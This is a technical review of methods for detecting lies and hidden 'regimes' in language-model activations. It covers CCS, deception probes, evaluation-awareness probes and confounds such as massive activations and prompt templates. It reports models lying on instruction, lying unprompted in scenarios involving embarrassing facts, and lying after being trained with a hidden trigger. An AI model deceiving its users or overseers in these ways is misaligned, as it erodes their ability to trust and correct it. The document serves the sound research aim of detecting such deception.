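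Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on lying because they knew of no suitable test at the time. In the closest experiment, they began each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' answers, so the unfamiliar format may have hurt UnifiedQA more than the false examples did.

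### Whichever difference is largest

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that a probe for any binary property of the questions can achieve a CCS loss as low as a probe for truth can. Let h be 1 for questions that mention an animal and 0 for all others, and set the probe's two probabilities to $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. They always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that a linear probe can express it or that training would find it.

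The paper's experiments address that gap. In one, the researchers gave the model Chinchilla-70B film reviews, each followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%) for CCS, the top principal component and k-means with two clusters. The last two methods instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts. CCS did so perfectly in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting values.

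This is puzzling at first, because both versions in a pair end with the same word, which should cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how the word can survive. Suppose the model represents the combination of the sentiment label and the final word as a feature of its own. The difference between the "positive" and "negative" versions might then be u + w for "Banana" prompts and u − w for "Shed" prompts. Truth adds t if the "positive" version is correct and −t if it is not. Subtracting the averages removes u, which leaves

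$$\pm t\pm w$$

If t and w are perpendicular, the pairs lie at the four corners of a rectangle. Let t have length 2 and w length 3. The word then accounts for 9/13, or 69%, of the variance, so it is the top principal component. K-means with two clusters also separates the pairs by word, because this leaves an average squared error of 4, compared with 9 for separating true from false. Both methods pick out the longer side of the rectangle, so they would find truth if the lengths were swapped.

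Real datasets often contain opinions, unlike endings such as "Banana". When the researchers added a randomly chosen statement that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion. This doesn't prove that the methods found a representation of her beliefs, because a probe could succeed by detecting whether Alice's word matched the label. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes then gave the same wrong answers as Alice, although k-means and the top principal component stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three other models.

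Characters are a more serious problem for lie detection than stray words. A model that can write as many different people probably represents many sets of beliefs, and a character's beliefs can be as logically consistent as the model's own. Adding more logical constraints to the loss would therefore not necessarily distinguish the model's beliefs from a character's.

### Removing the distraction first

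Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalisation as a remedy. They average the two activations in each pair, which cancels truth because every pair has one true and one false version, and leaves mostly shared content, such as "Banana" or "Shed". They cluster these averages with HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, then subtract each cluster's averages instead of the whole dataset's. In the example above, every "Banana" pair contains u + w, so subtracting it leaves only t or −t.

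On Mistral-7B with distracting words, this method raised the accuracy of the top principal component from 0.51 to 0.81 and that of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77. A probe trained with labels reached 0.94. The method's clusters capture the distraction, and truth is sought in what remains after removing them, so it should work best when the distraction forms distinct groups. Laurito and colleagues also say that the method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character.

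Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, including few-shot prompting and probes trained with labels on an easier task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. In the condition they call sycophancy, the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when they added extra punctuation to a random solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense instead.

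They also used political statements labelled both for accuracy and for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the predictions of nearly every method matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components. Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on only some of their tests and report that the results did not change their conclusions.

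They attribute the pattern to salience, but infer that sycophancy is more salient than tense partly from the damage it does. It would be more convincing to measure how far each feature moves the activations, like the lengths of t and w, and then predict which feature each method will find.

### A conflict score for lies

Even a perfect truth direction would flag errors of transcription and lines in a play along with lies. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looks for a trace of lying itself. The idea is that a model lying about something it knows has two competing answers, which make its activations more varied. For one layer, Nyoma stacks the activations of all L tokens into a matrix and computes its singular values, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The conflict score is the residual rank, the share outside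 the eight largest values:

$$\mathrm{RR}=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i\sigma_i}$$

averaged over layers.

Nyoma trained two versions of GPT-2 to separate the effect of conflict from the effect of giving a wrong answer. One version answered correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger, in which case it answered incorrectly. The other learned only the wrong answers, so it should have had no correct answers for them to conflict with. In the small GPT-2, residual rank was 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.077 for the same wrong answers from the second version, and 0.076 for honest answers.

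The trigger itself could explain this, since both low values come from prompts without it and the high value comes from prompts with it. Residual rank depends on length, because a matrix with L rows has at most L singular values. If the singular values were all equal, the score would be 1 − 8/L, which is 0.20 for 10 tokens and 0.38 for 13. Real singular values are far from equal, but a few extra tokens could still make a large difference in short prompts. Putting the trigger in front of honest answers would test this explanation.

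Nyoma also used three chat models without further training: two Qwen2.5 models and Phi-3-mini. Nyoma told each model that the true answer was wrong in a certain story and instructed it to stay in character. Nyoma kept only facts for which a model gave both a correct honest answer and a lie, which left 18, 40 and 34 pairs for the three models. In all 92 pairs, the lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer.

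*Rift* recovers honesty labels by assuming that the higher-scoring response in each pair is the lie. This works only if exactly one of the two is a lie, and anyone who made the pair by adding an instruction already knows which one it is. The score is harder to interpret for a single response. In the smallest chat model, hallucinations also scored higher than honest answers (0.208 against 0.176), so a high score could mean the model was unsure. In Phi-3-mini, however, the scores for lies did not overlap with those for honest answers or hallucinations.

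Because the instruction to lie made prompts longer, Nyoma repeated the test on 20 facts with filler added to the honest prompts. The lies still scored higher in every pair, averaging 0.238 against 0.179. But the filler was the word "Note:" repeated, which added length but little variety. A fairer comparison would use a story in which the true answer is right and the character gives it.

A bluffing game provides better evidence. In one condition, the model had to make the user believe a falsehood of its own invention, and in the honest condition it had to help a teammate. Nyoma describes the two prompts as nearly equal in length. All 35 lies, 24 from a Qwen model and 11 from Phi-3-mini, scored higher than the matching truths. However, the aim of misleading someone still came from the prompt.

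Nyoma tested whether the average difference between lying and honest activations in the smaller Qwen model causes lying. Adding the difference while the model was answering honestly produced a plausible false answer for none of eight facts, and subtracting it while the model was lying restored none of eight true answers. The difference is useful for recognising these lies, but there is no evidence that it causes them.

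### Several groups of detectors

If deception had one signature, a detector trained on one kind of lie should work on others. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the same true facts after either an honest or a deceptive system prompt, and trained probes to recognise which prompt the model had received. They made 16 prompt pairs for types of deception, such as bluffing and forgery, and seven for non-deceptive behaviour, such as joking and role-play.

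They then correlated the probes' scores over all the evaluation data and sorted the probes into five groups by hierarchical clustering. One group contains six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, with an average correlation of 0.85. Another six, including those for concealment, bluffing and overt lies, average only 0.53. The probes for backstabbing, hoaxes and pretence form a third group, and the probe for counterfeiting is in a group by itself. The fifth group consists of the seven non-deceptive controls.

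At most four groups therefore concern deception, and one of those has a single member. The groups consist of detectors rather than lies, and the detectors differ partly in the wording of their training prompts. Hierarchical clustering also produces groups when correlations vary gradually, so getting five groups is weak evidence that five distinct groups exist.

The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. Across ten sets of lies, the standard prompt pair reached an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best deception probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but part of that gain comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results.

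To avoid that, Natarajan and colleagues generated a dataset for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight types, compared with about three types expected by chance. The probes are therefore somewhat specific, but many probes did well on several of the types, which suggests they also share a component.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found much poorer transfer in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models wrote themselves. Ordinary linear probes trained on other data had an average AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Probes trained on half of each dataset, using activations after a follow-up question, averaged 0.93 on the other half. Each dataset therefore contains information that separates its lies from its honest answers, but this information could reflect a particular kind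 of lie or a quirk of the dataset.

In one dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they have answered correctly elsewhere. Linear probes transferred to this dataset scored only 0.13 to 0.14, so they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. If the probes had detected a weak but universal signature of deception, they would have scored slightly above 0.5. The reversal suggests that they had instead learned a feature that correlated with lying in the training data and with honesty in this dataset.

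### Lies without an instruction

Most of the lies in these experiments come from models prompted or trained to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) separated these lies from unprompted ones. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters answered questions in scenarios that included an embarrassing fact, such as a charity delivery with only 60% of the promised food. Most of the deceptive answers followed an added instruction to deceive, but 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers and 122 of the larger model's 2,928 did not.

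The detectors had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on the pooled set of all deceptive answers. They flagged only 9% of the unprompted lies in the smaller model (about 24 answers) and 2% in the larger (about 2). The pooled AUROCs were high despite this failure because instructed lies made up 91% and 96% of the deceptive answers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each deceptive answer with a truthful answer in the same scenario, which controls for differences between scenarios. Detectors trained on the models' own answers scored the unprompted lie higher than the truthful answer 61% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger, where chance is 50%. For instructed lies, the figure was 90 to 100% for every detector tested.

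This might mean that models process the two kinds of lie differently, or that the unprompted lies are only slightly deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that many of the unprompted lies mislead through omission or euphemism, and that some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer. In one scenario, the truthful and deceptive answers both included the fact that explosives had passed through a checkpoint, in nearly the same words, and the detector's scores for them differed by less than 0.01. Comparing unprompted lies with instructed lies that human readers judged equally subtle would help separate the two explanations.

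### Characters, compliance and wording

Von Klinski and colleagues studied role-play with 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. Three models produced 8,916 answers, half in character and half as an ordinary assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes separated the two sets well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But the system prompt alone revealed which answers were false, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character.

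The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt. One probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and another, based on asking the model "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A probe trained on answers that differed under the same system prompt hardly changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

Another test checked whether the probes tracked truth or obedience to instructions. The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible answers were "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the one that had survived the previous test scored 0.03. The exception scored 0.96, but its scores were inverted on other tests. Supervised probes can therefore have the same problem as CCS, since labels rule out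 only the features that don't vary with truth in the training data.

The researchers trained a new probe, adding true and false answers to prompts that demanded a false one. It scored 0.98 on the characters and 1.00 on the obedience test. The obedience result is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to break the link between truth and obedience. The character result suggests that a probe can still detect the model's usual answer while the model plays a character. But the probe measures whether a statement agrees with that answer, so it would flag both role-play and deception.

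*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined directions in activation space that can be found without labelled lies. The researchers had models play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each character, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. On three of four models, the resulting persona direction ranked lies from several datasets better than probes trained on a single dataset.

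It was probably detecting denials of knowledge. Of the 139 lies that Llama 3.3 70B told in the hazardous-knowledge dataset, 125 were such denials, so checking only whether an answer denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.92. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues selected answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The model did know the answer in 78 cases and didn't in 112. On Llama and Qwen, the three main persona directions did no better than the range for 1,000 random directions. On Gemma they only reached the edge of that range, and on Mistral one exceeded it.

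They built another direction from 60 questions whose answers the model knew and 60 whose answers nobody could know, each followed by the same scripted denial. This "knowledge direction" separated the denials after known questions from those after unknowable ones on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The direction may partly reflect differences between the questions themselves, since a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time. Still, the contrast with the persona directions suggests that detecting this kind of lie depends more on whether the model knows the answer than on a general signal of deception.

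### What a deception cluster could mean

A false denial combines two things, knowing the answer and denying it, and neither is deceptive on its own. Suppose that knowing moves an activation by a, not knowing by −a, claiming to know by b, and denying it by −b. The four combinations again form a rectangle:

| | Claims to know (+b) | Denies knowing (−b) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows (+a) | Honest | False denial |
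| Does not know (−a) | False claim | Honest |

The two false reports are at opposite corners, and so are the two honest ones. If the corners are equally common, the average false report and the average honest report are at the same point. So neither k-means with two clusters nor any single direction would separate false reports from honest ones. With four clusters, k-means could put the false denials in their own cluster, but knowledge and denial occurring together would be enough to produce that cluster, without any process specific to lying.

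If the model also represented the mismatch between what it knows and what it reports, false denials and false claims would share an activation component that honest answers lacked, even with the wording and the level of knowledge balanced. Finding this component would be good evidence for a common signature of misreporting. Existing studies mostly compare lies with honest answers that differ in instructions, wording or topic, so the clusters and directions they find could instead reflect obedience to a prompt, a character's voice or the language of denial.

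A representation of mismatch would still not show intent to deceive. A model may claim to know something because it overestimates its knowledge, and it may deny knowing something because its training discourages answers on that subject. To call the cluster deception, researchers would also need to show that these false reports are more common when misleading the reader would serve some goal than when it would not.

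## Confounds in language models and a worked test for a regime

Activations can cluster because of a prompt's wording or other confounds, even when the model reaches its answers in the same way. These confounds recur across inputs and samples, as head motion does in brain scans, so the clusters they produce can be stable and easy to replicate.

### A few very large numbers

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few entries in an activation vector can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. The massive entries are always in the same two positions in the vector and occur only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Setting these four numbers to zero lowered average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their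 usual values changed almost nothing. The model therefore depends on these entries, although they carry very little information about the text.

Suppose one token in 500 has an entry of 2,600, and all the other entries follow a bell curve with a median size of 0.2. In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, that one entry accounts for about 97% of the total variance. K-means with K = 2 would separate those tokens from the rest, and the two clusters would "explain" that 97%.

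Real models come close to this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that a single direction holds 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they tested. One SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction. Dropping the first token, a common precaution, lowered the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. Removing the direction itself is safer. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important SAE features that reappeared in another training run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

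Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that one entry in the input to a particular feed-forward step controls whether a token develops massive activations. A cluster of such tokens would be a confound, like a person's drowsiness during a brain scan. It would reflect a real event in the model but would not show whether the model recalled its answer.

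### Position and topic

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation at position t of text c into four parts:

$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\mathrm{pos}_t+\mathrm{ctx}_c+r_{c,t}$$

Here μ is the overall average, $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is what all texts have in common at position t, $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is what all positions in text c have in common, and $r_{c,t}$ is the remainder. On the same collection of web text, the size of the position part relative to the centred activations was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2. The position part traces a smooth curve, which k-means would cut into arcs. In a reasoning trace, those arcs could easily be mistaken for opening, middle and concluding phases.

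The text averages cluster by document and topic. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was 0.43 within a cluster and 0.17 between clusters. An analyst can subtract the position part with little risk if every kind of processing is equally common at every position. Subtracting the text part is riskier because it also removes any regime that lasts for the whole text.

A text's genre can also be detected in a model's activations. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, trained classifiers on Mistral-7B's activations to recognise genres such as narrative, speech and code. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.98 on generated texts and 0.71 on web pages. The classifiers did worse on a copy of the model with random weights, so detecting genre depends partly on what the model learned.

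Topic does not always dominate the clusters. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* clustered solutions by the size of the activations and gradients in each part of the model, and separately by the words in the solutions. The word clusters matched the mathematical topics more closely (adjusted Rand index 0.38) than the internal clusters did (0.10). In Qwen2.5-14B, paraphrasing moved 22% of problems to a different cluster. Of the problems with three requests for a different approach, 60% had solutions in more than one cluster, compared with at most 33% expected if such requests had no more effect than a paraphrase.

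This is good evidence that the clusters change with the approach, but a new approach can also change the length of a solution, which may affect the gradients. The paper's test for separate groups is much weaker because it compares the k-means clusters with random partitions, and k-means would beat those even on a single bell-shaped cloud.

A form of model stasis can occur in long conversations. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) clustered the text of conversations between language models and found that the clusters depended more on which conversation the text came from than on the stage of the conversation.

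### Template, length and punctuation

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests of similar length. When another model rewrote the requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as benchmark questions. Rewriting them in an academic tone without changing the layout had almost no effect. When the training data included both formats for both kinds of prompt, the error fell to 7.2%. Clustering is at least as vulnerable to this problem because it has no labels to steer it away from the layout.

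Prompt wording can change the results even when the task is identical. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and found the direction in activation space that separated each pair. The average cosine similarity was 0.37 between directions from different wordings and 0.9995 between directions from the same wording but different tasks. Depending on the wording, the correlation between a model's size and its apparent awareness of being tested ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. Adding more templates would therefore help much more than adding questions in the same template.

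A template can also change the processing itself. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) grouped prompts by the internal components the model used to choose between two names. GPT-2 Small's groups mainly followed the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's followed finer details of the template. Such clusters may reflect real differences in processing, but they would not correspond to general ways of answering questions.

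Response length is a particular problem for clusters that seem to capture falsehood, because a cluster of long responses could look like a cluster of false ones. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods do.

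Measuring before the answer begins reduces this problem but may not remove it. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measured the correlation between a model's confidence at the first token and the length of its answer. After accounting for correctness, the correlation was at most 0.04 in absolute value on the question set PopQA, but reached −0.18 on TriviaQA.

Many studies sample activations at punctuation, which is often not a neutral position. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-2 by setting the activations of chosen tokens to zero. In layer 4 and the last five layers, performance stayed high when every activation except the question mark's was zeroed, and fell when only the question mark's was zeroed. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) found that commas and articles also carry a surprising amount of context.

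Punctuation is a reasonable place to look for a regime, but the analyst should use the same mark every time. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break has massive activations and later ones do not. Fitting a switching model to sentence endings in the middle layers could therefore produce an initial regime that ends after the first sentence in every trace.

### An attempt to separate processing from content

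The 2026 forum post *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content* tried to detect how a model was reasoning, regardless of its topic. The author told Llama 3.2 3B to explain everyday topics in five modes: linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive and dialectical. Every prompt also required ordinary paragraphs, because formatting had revealed most of the modes in an earlier round that used a different set. The author then used a classifier to try to identify the mode from internal measurements, including attention patterns and changes in the stored information about earlier tokens.

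The classifier using internal measurements was right about 70% of the time on topics it was not trained on, compared with 20% by chance. But a classifier using only the words reached 68%. The internal classifier did better on the Socratic mode, identifying it 65% of the time, compared with 45% for the word classifier and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 reading the texts. However, there were only 18 Socratic texts, so the 65% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. On the contrastive mode, the word classifier did better, at 95% compared with 60%.

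Another control gave the model a Socratic system prompt and then a user instruction to write linearly. The measurements could not distinguish these responses from ordinary linear ones. The author concludes that the measurements track what the model does rather than the prompt's wording. The control does rule out the prompt's wording as a simple explanation, but the responses also read as linear, so a classifier that tracked the text would have given the same result.

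The claim that the signal is independent of meaning rests mainly on a further comparison. After training a nonlinear network with the mode labels, the author could identify the mode 78% of the time from the internal measurements and 14% of the time from word counts. Yet the earlier classifier had reached 68% from word counts. The drop to below chance shows that the network overfitted the word counts, so the 14% figure is weak evidence of how much information the words contain.

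The experiment also gives little reason to think clustering would have found the five modes. With linear projections, the average silhouette was negative, so texts tended to lie closer to another mode than to their own. The network raised it to 0.18, but only by using the labels.

### From two clusters to 52

Even with the confounds under control, different methods can give very different values of K. Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected new metaphors on twelve topics from 15 models and tried three clustering methods:

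| Method | Clusters per topic |
|---|---|
| Mixture model with BIC, 128 dimensions | 22 to 41 |
| Mixture model with BIC, 256 dimensions | 20 to 52 |
| Density-based clustering (HDBSCAN) | 6 to 17 |
| Spectral eigengap | 4 to 23 |

The methods also disagreed about the number of clusters in 2,150 of Jiang and colleagues' own responses. The mixture model gave 42 or 44, density-based clustering gave five, and the eigengap gave four. One would expect the mixture model's high counts if BIC were adding components to fit an odd shape. All three results contradict the claim of two clusters.

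A language model labelled what each new response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and the next most common comparison, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%. One large group and many small ones have no obvious number of clusters, K, because the count depends on how small a group the analyst includes.

Schaeffer and colleagues clustered text embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from finished text. Their result is a reason for caution in choosing K, but it is not direct evidence about the activations of the models that wrote the metaphors.

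### A study of recall and guessing

Suppose an analyst wants to test whether recall and guessing are separate regimes in one open model. The sample sizes and thresholds in this design are illustrative.

The analyst writes eight templates that ask for a country, such as "In which country was this person born? Answer:", with a real person's name in the question. A colleague puts each question to the model in five phrasings, ten times each, and labels it "recalled" if at least 90% of the answers are right, "guessed" if no country accounts for half of the answers, and "in between" otherwise. No question uses a name that suggests a country, which the colleague checks with invented names of similar origin. Astrid Lindgren is left out, for example, because her name alone suggests Sweden.

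For each template, the colleague selects 200 recalled, 200 guessed and 100 in-between questions, for a total of 4,000 across all templates. The three sets are matched so that the names have the same length in tokens, the people have similar numbers of page views, and the model's answers have the same mix of countries. Without this matching, the clusters could reflect how famous the person is or which word comes next. The colleague hides the labels from the analyst.

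The analyst records the activation at the final colon, before the model writes anything. Every prompt has the same number of tokens, so position and punctuation are constant. The analyst also looks for massive activations, which Sun and colleagues loosely define as entries above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median, and removes any direction they dominate.

Next, the analyst subtracts each template's average activation. This is safe only if recall is equally common in every template, as it is in this design. Suppose instead that 80% of the answers in one template are recalled and 20% in another, and that recalled and guessed answers differ by 1 along some direction. After the subtraction, recalled answers are at 0.2 and guesses at −0.8 in the first template, and at 0.8 and −0.2 in the second. The two groups have become four, so even a perfect clustering algorithm could report four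 regimes.

**Choosing K.** The analyst divides the people into two halves and uses the first to choose the layer, the number of dimensions and K. The analyst fits Gaussian mixtures with K from 1 to 8, picks the K that best predicts data left out of the fitting, and fixes all these choices before using the second half. K = 1 is an option, so the analyst can find that there are no groups. The labels stay hidden so that they cannot influence K the way error rates did in the study by Mao and colleagues.

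**Null models.** The analyst then creates artificial datasets that contain a single cloud with the same average μ and covariance S as the real data. The first null model is an ordinary bell-shaped cloud. The second has heavier tails:

$$x=\mu+\sqrt{\frac{\nu-2}{W}}\,Lz,\qquad LL^\top=S$$

Here z is a vector of independent standard normal variables, and W is drawn from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. A small W pushes a point outwards in every direction, so ν controls how heavy the tails are. The excess kurtosis in each direction is 6/(ν − 4), so if the real data have an excess kurtosis of 3, the analyst would set ν to 6. A third null model, with skew, would also be useful.

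The analyst draws 999 datasets from each null model and repeats the whole procedure on each, including the choice of K. The test score is how much better K clouds predict the second half than one cloud does. If the real data score higher than the datasets drawn from the ordinary cloud but not higher than those drawn from the heavy-tailed one, the extra clusters probably describe tails.

To measure the test's power, the analyst also generates artificial data containing two groups whose centres are three standard deviations apart, and checks how often the procedure finds them.

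**Agreement.** The adjusted Rand index measures agreement between repeated fits, between fits to the two halves applied to the same questions, and between questions and their paraphrases. For two equally large clusters, if a share a of the questions stays in the same cluster, the index is

$$(2a-1)^2$$

so 90% agreement gives 0.64. A long single cloud can also score well on restarts and halves, so the analyst should compare those two scores with the scores from the null models.

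The colleague waits until this point to reveal which answers the model recalled. The analyst then checks whether the clusters separate recall from guessing within each template and at each level of popularity, and whether template, country or page views predict the clusters better than the recall labels do. If recall and guessing are the ends of one scale, the in-between questions should lie between the two centres.

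**Intervention.** Finally, the analyst takes questions from the second half and moves their activations from the recall centre towards the guessing centre. Fewer correct answers would be weak evidence, since almost any large disturbance could cause them. Saynova and colleagues found that recall depends more on attention to the name than guessing does, which allows a more specific prediction. If the clusters reflect this difference and the intervention comes early enough in the network, blocking attention to the name in later layers should have less effect after the move.

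The control is a push of the same size in a random direction. A completely random direction is too weak a control, because in 4,096 dimensions its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 1/64. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used random directions that matched its trained probes' statistics. The analyst could take the difference between two randomly chosen activations from the same template, rescale it to the length of the push being tested, and repeat this 200 times.

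| Test | Expected if there is a regime | Evidence against a regime |
|---|---|---|
| Null models | Real data score higher than 95% of the datasets from each null model | A single cloud scores as well, although the method usually finds planted groups |
| Restarts and halves | Index above 0.8, and higher than in the null data | Index below 0.5, or no higher than in the null data |
| Paraphrases | Index above 0.64 | Clusters change with the wording |
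| Labels | Clusters separate recall from guessing in every template | Clusters follow country, template or popularity |
| In-between questions | Most lie near one centre or the other | Most lie midway |
| Intervention | The name matters less, beyond the effect of 95% of random directions | Random directions have a similar effect |

The results could also be mixed. The clusters might match the labels and the intervention might work, but a single cloud might fit the data equally well. In that case, recall and guessing would probably be two ends of a continuum that affects the model's answers. That would be a useful discovery, but it would not show two separate regimes. A negative result would apply only to the model, questions and layer tested.

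### Naming a process from a pattern

Calling a cluster "recall" because it contains many recalled answers is reverse inference, the neuroscience term for inferring a mental process from a pattern of activity. The experiment measures how often the pattern appears when the process occurs, but the name depends on how often the process is occurring when the pattern appears. These two frequencies can differ greatly if the process is rare or if other processes produce the same pattern.

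Suppose 2% of a model's responses are deceptive, and a cluster contains 80% of the deceptive responses and 5% of the rest. These numbers are also illustrative. Out of 10,000 responses, 200 are deceptive and 160 of those are in the cluster. Of the 9,800 others, 490 are in it too. The share of the cluster that is deceptive is

$$\frac{0.80\times0.02}{0.80\times0.02+0.05\times0.98}=\frac{160}{650}\approx25\%$$

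About three quarters of the responses in this "deception cluster" are therefore not deceptive. On a test set where half of the responses were deceptive, the same cluster would be 94% deceptive, and its name would seem well justified. For the cluster to be 90% deceptive in ordinary use, it could contain only about 0.18% of all non-deceptive responses.

Descriptions written by a model do not solve this problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions usually get the theme right but can invent details, such as a king the text never mentions. The researchers cannot directly check whether a description of a model's beliefs is true, so they test whether altering the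 input changes the descriptions as expected.

Lurie and colleagues similarly argue that analysing brain signals can show that connectivity changes, but that finding the cause requires other evidence, such as independent measures of a person's mental state or experiments that alter brain activity. For a deception cluster, the analyst could randomly sample its members from ordinary use, including those that look harmless, and check how many mislead anyone.
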